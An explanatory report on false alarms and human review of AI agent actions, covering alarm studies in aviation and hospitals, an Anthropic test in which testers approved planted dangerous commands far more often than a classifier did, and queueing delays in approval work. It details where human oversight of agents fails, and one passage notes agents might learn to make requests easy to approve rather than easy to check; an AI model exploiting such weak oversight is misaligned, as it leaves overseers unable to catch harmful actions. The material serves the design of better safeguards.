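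Most of the loss in sensitivity came from students believing false alarms. The agreement rates imply that students with the false-alarm aid reported a failure in about 30% of the trials that had none, compared with 7% for students with the perfect aid. A reviewer who behaved this way would release few dangerous actions but refuse many harmless ones.

False alarms also weakened reliance, contrary to the theory. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. They seem to have kept checking it anyway, because their tracking suffered even while the aid was silent. Their average tracking error was 243, against 182 for students whose aid missed failures, though that difference was not statistically significant. The report gives 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, but these figures are probably swapped, because it also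 says that the perfect aid seemed to help. Either way, both are much lower than 243.

A loss of trust would explain why students doubted a silence that was completely reliable. Dixon and colleagues also suggest that the extra announcements may have distracted students, or that students may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster.

The experiment was small, with eight students in each group, and the false-alarm aid was nearly useless. It gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, and a failure occurred in 56% of those trials, compared with 50% of all trials. An alert from the invented firm's monitor is much more informative, since it multiplies the odds of danger by 40, but it is also much more likely to be false.

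### How closely response follows reliability

People often respond less to alarms that are right less often. In a pattern called *probability matching*, the share of alarms they respond to is roughly the share that turn out to be true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described this in 1995 for alarms of varying reliability. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that it may affect how doctors treat alerts.

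Matching is a poor strategy if people choose at random which alarms to answer. If 25% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them will miss three quarters of the true ones. Operators at the invented firm would answer about 8 of their 208 daily alerts and catch a dangerous action about once every three days. They should check every alert if a check is worth the effort, and none if it isn't. Answering only some alerts makes sense when people can tell which ones are worth checking.

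Moderate changes in reliability can reduce compliance without doing harm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task while a display warned of possible collisions. In one experiment, the basic alert produced 10 false alerts and 10 misses in 80 encounters with other aircraft. In another, a lower threshold produced 16 false alerts and 4 misses, so precision fell from 78% to 72%. With the lower threshold, pilots complied less with the alerts but judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task.

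Wickens and Colcombe had expected that slower responses might improve accuracy, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft approach each other. With the lower threshold, the monitor also missed fewer conflicts, so pilots had more reason to trust it when it gave no alert. The students in the Illinois experiment got no such benefit in exchange for the false alarms, because the perfect aid used for comparison also missed nothing.

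False alarms may make people trust a monitor's silence less than they should. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained one. Before each image, a red cue predicted a 3 or a green cue predicted none. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. Students in the 75% group gave the green cues no measurable weight. The false red cues had apparently made them distrust the green ones too, as the loss-of-trust explanation predicts.

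The same students would have scored better if they had followed the cues without looking at the images. Wickens and Colcombe describe the opposite mistake, in which people keep using an aid so unreliable that they would do better to ignore it. Neither mistake fits the idea that people discount alerts in a fully rational way.

All three laboratory studies presented a danger in about half of the trials. None of them tested how people respond to one true alert after hundreds of false ones, so evidence on that question has to come from real workplaces.

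### Air traffic controllers who acted first

Air traffic control is the clearest case in which false alerts did little harm. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks recorded around the time of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the change took and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

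Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but the share varied between facilities. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true alerts, although they should have if false alerts dulled controllers' responses. They also had no more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other.

Air traffic controllers can see the traffic on their own displays, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. Controllers who have already spotted a conflict don't need to believe the alarm, and the others can look at the two aircraft and judge whether it is right. Because the alert is a backup, its credibility matters less than it would if it were the only sign of danger.

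This finding comes from comparing rates at only five facilities, where about half of the alerts were true, a much higher share than for most of the monitors in hospitals and computer security. Controllers might not respond as well if only 4% of their alerts were true.

Other studies of controllers report more unnecessary alerts but give less evidence of how these affect responses to true ones. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were unnecessary in en-route facilities, which handle aircraft between airports. In facilities that handle aircraft near airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. The estimates depend partly on whether and when controllers responded to each alert, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored might count as unnecessary. The estimates therefore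 can't be used to test whether controllers were right not to respond.

The sound of an alert may also matter. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which concerns West African airspace, warns that controllers may start to disregard alerts if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as the system's other alarms. Controllers would have to look at the screen to tell the unreliable alarm from the reliable ones, so ignoring the sound would mean ignoring both.

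### Overload against desensitisation in clinics

Ancker and colleagues wanted to distinguish overload from desensitisation. They analysed records from 2010 to mid-2013 for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

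The researchers tested for desensitisation with six reminders that the network introduced during the study. If desensitisation had occurred, acceptance should have been highest in the first months and then fallen. Only a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 followed that pattern, and late in the season many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly before declining, and acceptance of the remaining three showed no clear trend.

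This is weak evidence against desensitisation, since a typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have become used to them before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The doctors may have become desensitised, but they may also have learned that the alerts seldom led to a suitable patient.

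The results on overload were mixed:

- Clinicians who saw more patients, or had more appointments, were no less likely to accept reminders.
- For each additional reminder that a clinician typically received per visit, the likelihood of accepting any one reminder was 30% lower (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%).
- For each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year, acceptance was 10% lower.

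The 30% is a relative change. If a clinician with three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, a similar clinician with four would accept about 14%.

Most of that fall could have occurred simply because the acceptance rate was divided by more reminders. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If one more reminder arrived and the clinician accepted as many as before, the acceptance rate would drop by 24%, which is well within the study's margin of error. The clinicians may therefore have gone on accepting the same useful reminders while receiving more useless ones. Ancker and colleagues could not check this, because nobody had judged which of the million-odd alerts were appropriate.

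Clinicians' responses to repeated reminders also seem to reflect considered judgement, at least partly. They overrode 88% of repeats for the same patient when they had overridden the first reminder, but only 52% when they had accepted it. A doctor who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test has no reason to change that decision just because the reminder appears again.

The results for drug alerts were less clear because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had little room to fall. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept an alert. Ancker and colleagues suggest that doctors' longer training in pharmacology may make them more willing to trust their own judgement.

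Two smaller studies that the paper cites provide better evidence of overload. In one, expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts, and the only factor associated with them was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. This is more informative than a count of all overrides, because people should have heeded these warnings. The other study was a randomised trial of public health messages, in which each extra message per week reduced recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. The random assignment rules out many other explanations, although forgetting a message is different from ignoring an alarm.

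### How long nurses take to answer an alarm

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or blood oxygen leaves its set range. Many of these alarms are *non-actionable*, meaning they call for no treatment or consultation, because the reading is wrong or is correct but unimportant.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed the care of 40 patients at a children's hospital. They timed how long 36 nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward.

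Nurses were slower when the same patient had recently set off many non-actionable alarms. The table gives response times in minutes, both as observed and as estimated by a statistical model:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, observed median | Intensive care, model | Ward, observed median | Ward, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
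| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

On the ward, the slowest responses became much slower as recent false alarms increased, although the observed median response time did not rise steadily. Nurses answered three quarters of the alarms within about 18 minutes when there had been few recent false ones, but took almost 58 minutes to answer the same share when there had been 80 or more.

These delays fit all four explanations. A nurse who has answered 80 useless alarms from one child has good reason to expect the next will be useless too. The nurse may also be busier, or the child may differ in some other way, and the study was too small to adjust for such differences.

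A larger study by the same group did adjust for them, and the effect disappeared. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the researchers filmed the care of 100 children, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms. Only 50 were actionable. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, but several other things did:

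| Circumstance | Median response (minutes) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| Nurse caring for one patient (compared with more than two) | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Most of these differences suggest that nurses were judging how likely and how serious the danger was. A relative at the bedside can call for help, and a child who has already needed treatment may need it again. Nurses probably responded quickly to alarms for lethal rhythms more because of the stakes than because the alarms were accurate. In the group's earlier study, all five alarms for critical heart rhythms were false, but it would still be reckless to leave one unanswered for ten minutes.

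Nurses with a single patient also responded to alarms about three times as fast as those with more than two, and HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times grew by 15% with every hour of a shift. The article also quotes the researchers' suggestion that years of exposure to useless alarms may affect response times more than exposure in the previous two hours. Experienced nurses responded more slowly, which fits that idea, but they may also be better at recognising an alarm that can wait.

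Other observations suggest that people attend to alarms selectively. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues recorded nearly 6,000 critical alarms from ten infants in a Dutch intensive care unit. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms. But half of the low blood oxygen alarms, the most common type, ended within 10 seconds. Nurses were more likely to come when an alarm lasted longer or signalled a slow heartbeat. They also carried handheld devices that showed each alarm, and most said they considered other information, such as the infant's history, before deciding whether to go.

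*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) followed nurses at another large children's hospital. The nine nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *nurses failed to respond to nearly 70 of alarms in pediatric unit*. The reason they gave most often was that the situation was reassuring, for example because a medical team was already in the room.

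None of these studies included enough actionable alarms to show whether false alarms made nurses slower to respond to emergencies. With only 50 actionable alarms among 11,745, even a large delay in responding to them would be hard to detect.

Researchers can include more true alarms in a simulation, but they have to report them separately from false ones. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018), 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after mannequins. With the monitor's default settings, staff received 18 alarms and dealt with 68.9% of them. With settings adjusted to the patient, they received 11 alarms and dealt with 86.7%.

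These percentages are weaker evidence for removing useless alarms than they seem, because both versions contained the same eight actionable alarms. Staff could have produced almost exactly these percentages by answering all eight in both versions, plus about half of the non-actionable ones. A clearer benefit was that staff mishandled 2.6% of the alarms they dealt with instead of 9.5%. They also rated their workload somewhat lower.

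### Feeling fatigued and missing alarms

Recent research relies heavily on what clinicians say about their own fatigue. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found reports of headaches, anxiety, exhaustion and indifference to alarms. They cite a finding that 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue had led to alarms being silenced or ignored. Such reports show that alarms burden nurses, which is a good reason to reduce them, but not how many true alarms nurses missed. The review also included studies regardless of their quality.

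The review also describes deaths after staff switched monitoring off. In one case, staff silenced the alarms after an operation and did not turn them back on, and the patient died of breathing trouble that nobody noticed. Switching off an annoying alarm is more dangerous than answering it slowly, because it removes every later alert. This harm doesn't show up in response times, which can only be measured for alarms that sound.

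How people feel about alarms doesn't always match how they respond to them. The Dutch nurses didn't feel that they received more alarms than they could handle, and they considered most critical alarms relevant, but they went promptly to only about a quarter of them. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Many of the doctors recognised familiar alerts by a title or a colour and dismissed them at once, without feeling fatigued. Some said that even an alert they dismissed quickly had made them think about the risk.

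Other accounts in the interviews sound much more like desensitisation. Doctors said they no longer noticed some alerts, or clicked through them automatically. Some became careful again after making a mistake, but the habit eventually returned. One doctor admitted to dismissing an alert because they had read it before, without checking which drugs it named. Doctors who do this can miss a more dangerous combination of drugs that triggers the same alert.

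Newton and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask clinicians about fatigue as well as measure their behaviour, because override rates don't show what someone was thinking. But interviews are a poor way to count missed warnings, since a doctor who clicks past an alert without reading it will not know whether it was true.

### When false alarms dull the response

False alarms make people respond more slowly and check more for themselves, but whether this causes them to miss true alerts depends mostly on how much they can learn by checking. A developer can recognise a false alert about a backup they requested, and a controller can check an alert about two aircraft by looking at them. A payments clerk who receives an alert about an unfamiliar supplier may know only what the alert says and that 25 of the last 26 were wrong. The clerk is far more likely to release a fraudulent payment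 than the developer is to approve a harmful action, even if both are equally attentive.

False alerts are most dangerous when they look like true ones, the alert is the only sign of trouble, and the person has little time to investigate. More false alerts then take up time the person needs for the true ones, and the evidence on inappropriate overrides suggests that the person will override some true ones too. The evidence that repetition alone makes people ignore alerts is weaker, so changing an alert's appearance is unlikely to help much if the alert is still usually wrong.

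This weakens the general claim that operators ignore warnings, but it also limits the case for advice to situations where operators have information the monitor lacks. Blocking the action doesn't remove the problem, since the approver may have even less information than the operator. A second automated check reduces the number of alerts, but the person who receives the rest still needs a way to tell which are true.

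## Whether people asked to approve every action catch the dangerous one

Users can't overlook an approval prompt, because the work stops until somebody answers, but they can still approve a command they should have refused. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the agent asks before most commands, whether or not anything looks wrong with them.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published a direct test of this in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

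The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only the classifier stopped 800 of them and only the tester stopped 6, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
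| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having them review everything the classifier allowed would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

The table is weaker evidence about people who review only what a monitor has flagged. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier stopped, but nobody had told them that those commands looked suspicious. A warning would probably have made them check more carefully.

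Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like fatigue, but testers were missing most dangerous commands even before fatigue could set in. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, which would have prevented only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, which would be a longer-lasting kind of fatigue that a rest during the session wouldn't cure.

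The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A developer who might lose a week's work could well read more carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them usually try harder. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study, which is a more serious gap. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Figures from elsewhere allow a rough estimate. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test. If those rates held for harmless commands in the study, a tester's refusal would multiply the odds that a command was dangerous by about 4.5, and a block by the classifier would multiply them by about 220. The missing figures could narrow the classifier's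 lead but are unlikely to reverse it, because the classifier would have to block about 20% of harmless commands before its blocks were as weak evidence of danger as the testers' refusals.

### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove inattention, just as a high override rate doesn't. At the invented firm, a perfect reviewer who saw all 10,000 actions would approve 99.9% of them. The planted command is much better evidence, because the researchers knew approving it was a mistake.

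The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely, which may be true, but the gap between 39% and 3% is partly due to a difference in what people were judging. A user can reject a safe plan because they would prefer another approach, but they have much less reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

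Users' settings are better evidence that many want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow a program such as Python to run whatever code it receives, which is nearly as permissive. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode, where the user's attention makes no difference because the prompts never appear.

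Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer approval prompts. People said their decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. How closely they looked also depended on their trust in the agent and on time pressure. So some quick approvals reflect a judgement that the command is routine, but others may come from fatigue. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, which a "don't ask again" button does by turning one click into a standing rule.

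Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users hear about more incidents and also answer more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports, and the 61% includes developers who did this for only one type of action, but reviewing code evidently doesn't make someone review commands. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

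The prompt may also give people too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which even an attentive user can't judge from the script's name.

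### Why people miss what is rare

People also miss dangerous things because those things are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have studied it mostly in visual search, where someone looks for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers screen images of artificial luggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, their miss rate rose about fourfold.

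The effect also appears in experts doing their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of their cases that were cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases were cancers.

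| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference, because the radiologists missed fewer cancers in the experimental session, a sitting of about three hours. The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the session was an experiment and that a mistake there would harm nobody. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the session, which would mean the real effect is larger than the measured one. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

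Rarity mainly changes how much evidence people demand before they call something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. In most of the studies, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, so the results provide little evidence about a danger as rare as the invented firm's 0.1%.

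People may be more likely to miss targets that are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that mobile game players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

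Demanding more evidence of danger because dangerous commands are rare is a poor policy for an approver, who can waste a minute by refusing a harmless command but lose a database by approving a dangerous one. Bayes' theorem implies that the policy is sensible if both mistakes do about the same harm.

Rarity and inattention are hard to separate completely. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the trials asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If that is right, people miss rare targets partly because long runs without one are boring. A bored approver's attention can start to drift long before they get tired, so the remedy would still differ from the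 remedy for fatigue.

The low-prevalence effect probably contributed to the result in Anthropic's study, where each tester met one dangerous command among many harmless ones, but it can hardly explain all of it. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers at a prevalence of about 1%, while the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Radiologists reading mammograms are only looking for cancer, whereas the testers were trying to get coding work done and the prompts interrupted them. Anthropic did not test people whose only task was to look for dangerous commands, or sessions in which such commands were common, so its results can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of having other work to do.

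### Redesigning the work around the approver

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies have given people a job nobody could do well. A user must pursue their own goal while judging the safety of every step, from information that arrives faster than anyone can read it. The paper also argues that long use of automated systems weakens the attention and skill the job needs. If developers then count approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to make requests that are easy to approve rather than easy to check.

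On this view, the 13.6% measures a badly designed prompt rather than the limit of human judgement. The objection is fair, because Anthropic compared the classifier with people answering raw prompts, not with the best human review a firm could arrange. But Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence about lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from people's own reports. They propose dozens of remedies and recommend combining several, though the evidence for the main ones is uneven.

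**Fewer and larger decisions.** *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for asking reviewers to make fewer decisions. It imagines one monitor whose reviewer gets five questions and reads each carefully, and another whose reviewer gets hundreds and, by the three-hundredth, approves a malicious action without reading it. Anthropic's figures suggest that asking less often helps, but less than the paper implies. Testers were about three times as likely to catch a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 prompts, but even early on they let through five in six.

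Cutting the number of prompts should help more if it also raises the share that concern dangerous actions. At the invented firm, that share would be 0.1% if approvers saw every action, 4% if they saw only flagged actions, and about 17% after a second automated pass. The research on rare targets suggests that people would be more willing to refuse when the share is higher.

Another option is to ask people to approve a whole plan or a finished batch of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that people who approve plans or file edits usually get much more information than people who approve commands, who often see a single line of code. There is little evidence so far that this helps people catch more dangerous actions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during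 a task to one confirmation at the end, but that preference doesn't show which method catches more dangerous actions.

They also describe a less encouraging experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote a policy in advance stating which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either other method. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time, so asking about each action did not work well either.

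Another weakness of plans is that the agent may not follow them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. The command in Anthropic's study would not have appeared in any plan, so reading the plan closely would not have made a user safer unless something also compared each command with it. Reviewing a finished batch avoids this problem, but only for actions the reviewer can still undo.

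**Planted test cases.** Airports in many countries project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing the same with agents by planting known errors and giving reviewers a break or more training if they miss them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched 250 displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, the students found more of the real ones, and false alarms stayed rare.

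The benefit did not carry over to a different target. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When the planted displays all contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Planted deletions might therefore not help an approver notice a leaked password.

It is also unclear whether planted cases are the best use of people's time. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted cases with having two people read every image, keeping the workload equal. With planted cases, observers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. They decided against recommending a clinical trial. With only seven pairs of observers in each experiment, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. More false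 alarms would also be acceptable in a system where a wrong refusal causes a one-minute delay.

At the invented firm, adding 42 planted commands to the 208 daily alerts would raise the share of dangerous-looking cases from 4% to 20%, for about a fifth more work. The firm would also learn its approvers' actual catch rate, which it can't learn by counting approvals. It should be careful about what feedback it gives them, though. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people received feedback after every trial, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted cases work by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback itself.

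The evidence for breaks and rotation is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 experts. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. They became faster, and the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. These experts set their own pace and chose when to rest, which an approver with an agent waiting may be unable to do. The paper also cites a study of baggage screeners that found no difference in detection between those who worked for 20 minutes and those who could work for up to an hour.

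Anthropic's testers got worse at stopping dangerous commands during a session, so a rest might help some approvers. But even a break that restored the testers completely would only bring them back to stopping about 17% of those commands.

**Separate reviewers.** Adding a second reviewer of the same kind has limited benefit. If two testers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 25%, for twice the work. Their mistakes would probably overlap, so they would catch fewer. Becker and colleagues report that experiments on double reading have produced conflicting results about whether it reduces the low-prevalence effect, and Chen and Howe cite a finding that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

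Mitchell and colleagues propose a different kind of separation, in which the reviewer does not benefit from approving the action and has the expertise to judge it. Someone whose whole job is to look for dangerous commands would be in a position more like the radiologist's than the tester's, and the radiologist's lower miss rate is a reason to try this. The drawback is that a separate reviewer lacks the developer's context. The developer knows whether they asked the agent to delete a folder, but the reviewer has to find out, and the agent can't continue until they do.

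## How approval queues slow down and lose accuracy

While an approver looks into one held action, other alerts keep arriving. The invented firm's monitor raises 208 alerts in an eight-hour day, or 26 an hour. Even if an approver spent two minutes on each, and so could clear 30 an hour, the average action would stay on hold for about 15 minutes.

### How long a hold lasts

A queue forms because alerts arrive unevenly. If five arrive within a minute, an approver who can review only four more alerts an hour than arrive on average will take a long time to catch up. Quiet spells beforehand don't prevent this, because nobody can review an alert before it arrives.

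Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for a queue with one approver:

$$\text{average time on hold} = \frac{1}{\text{clearing rate} - \text{arrival rate}} = \frac{1}{30 - 26}\text{ hours} = 15\text{ minutes}$$

This includes the two minutes of review, so the average action waits 13 minutes before anyone looks at it. The delay depends on the gap between the two rates, and it grows quickly as the gap closes:

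| False-positive rate | Alerts per hour | Share of the approver's time spent reviewing | Average time on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 20% | 2.5 minutes |
| 1% | 13.5 | 45% | 3.6 minutes |
| 2% | 26 | 87% | 15 minutes |
| 2.2% | 28.5 | 95% | 39 minutes |
| 3% | 38 | Over 100% | Keeps growing |

At 3%, alerts arrive faster than the approver can clear them. The backlog would reach about 68 actions by the end of the day, more than two hours' work, and would never clear unless alerts slowed down or someone worked overtime.

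The formula makes several assumptions:

- Alerts arrive independently of each other, at a steady average rate.
- Review times vary widely around their average, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- One approver takes the alerts in order, without breaks, and works at the same speed however long the queue is.
- The queue has been running long enough to settle down.

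Real queues break these assumptions. Holds will be longer if alerts come in bursts, as they may when one agent keeps repeating a flagged command. They will be shorter if the queue starts empty each morning, because a queue this busy takes hours to reach its average length.

The spread of review times also matters. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

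$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1 + c^2}{2} \times s$$

Here ρ is the share of time the approver is busy, *s* is the average review time, and *c*² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average hold at the firm would be 8.5 minutes instead of 15. If nine reviews in ten took one minute and the tenth took 11, the average review would still last two minutes, but the average hold would be 23 minutes, because a few difficult cases can delay everything behind them.

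### Delays in a chain of actions

Most of an agent's actions depend on earlier ones, so holding one action usually delays others. In a task of 100 checked steps, a 2% false-positive rate stops 87% of harmless runs at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a 0.4% rate stops 33%. Both figures assume that false alerts occur at random. If they cluster in certain kinds of task, fewer runs will stop, but those that do will stop more often.

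When each step has to wait for the one before, the delays add up. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the average run has two false alerts that each hold it for 15 minutes, a total of 30 minutes. At 0.4%, it has an average of 0.4 false alerts of 2.5 minutes each, a total of one minute. Cutting the false-positive rate to a fifth therefore cuts the delay per run to a thirtieth, because there are fewer holds and each one is shorter.

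Splitting the task among several agents helps only partly. If ten agents share the 100 steps and work in parallel, their holds overlap instead of adding up, but there is still an 87% chance that combining their results will have to wait for at least one of them. One hold can also delay several agents that need the same result. If five agents are waiting for a database change and the monitor holds the backup that has to come first, a 15-minute hold wastes 75 minutes of agents' time. A hold that begins just after the approver goes home may last 16 hours.

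A decision can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose an agent asks to delete an unused folder, and another agent saves its work there while the request is waiting. The approver's decision may be correct given the prompt and still destroy the work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends checking again that an action is authorised when it runs, especially after a delay or a change of context.

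Some designs only partly recheck actions that have waited for approval. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a control system for AI agents that repeats its checks if a human operator edits the held action. If the action has only waited, the system doesn't repeat them all, although limits built into the agent's tools still apply. A simple rule takes only milliseconds to check, so a firm with long queues could easily check it again. But if the situation has changed, the action may have to go back into the queue.

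### Why busy approvers check less

The easiest way to shorten a queue is to spend less time on each alert. If the firm's approver spent one minute on each alert instead of two, the average hold would fall from 15 minutes to under two minutes. A more careful approver who spent two and a half minutes on each would clear only 24 alerts an hour, and the backlog would grow all day. A manager who looked only at waiting times would prefer the hasty approver.

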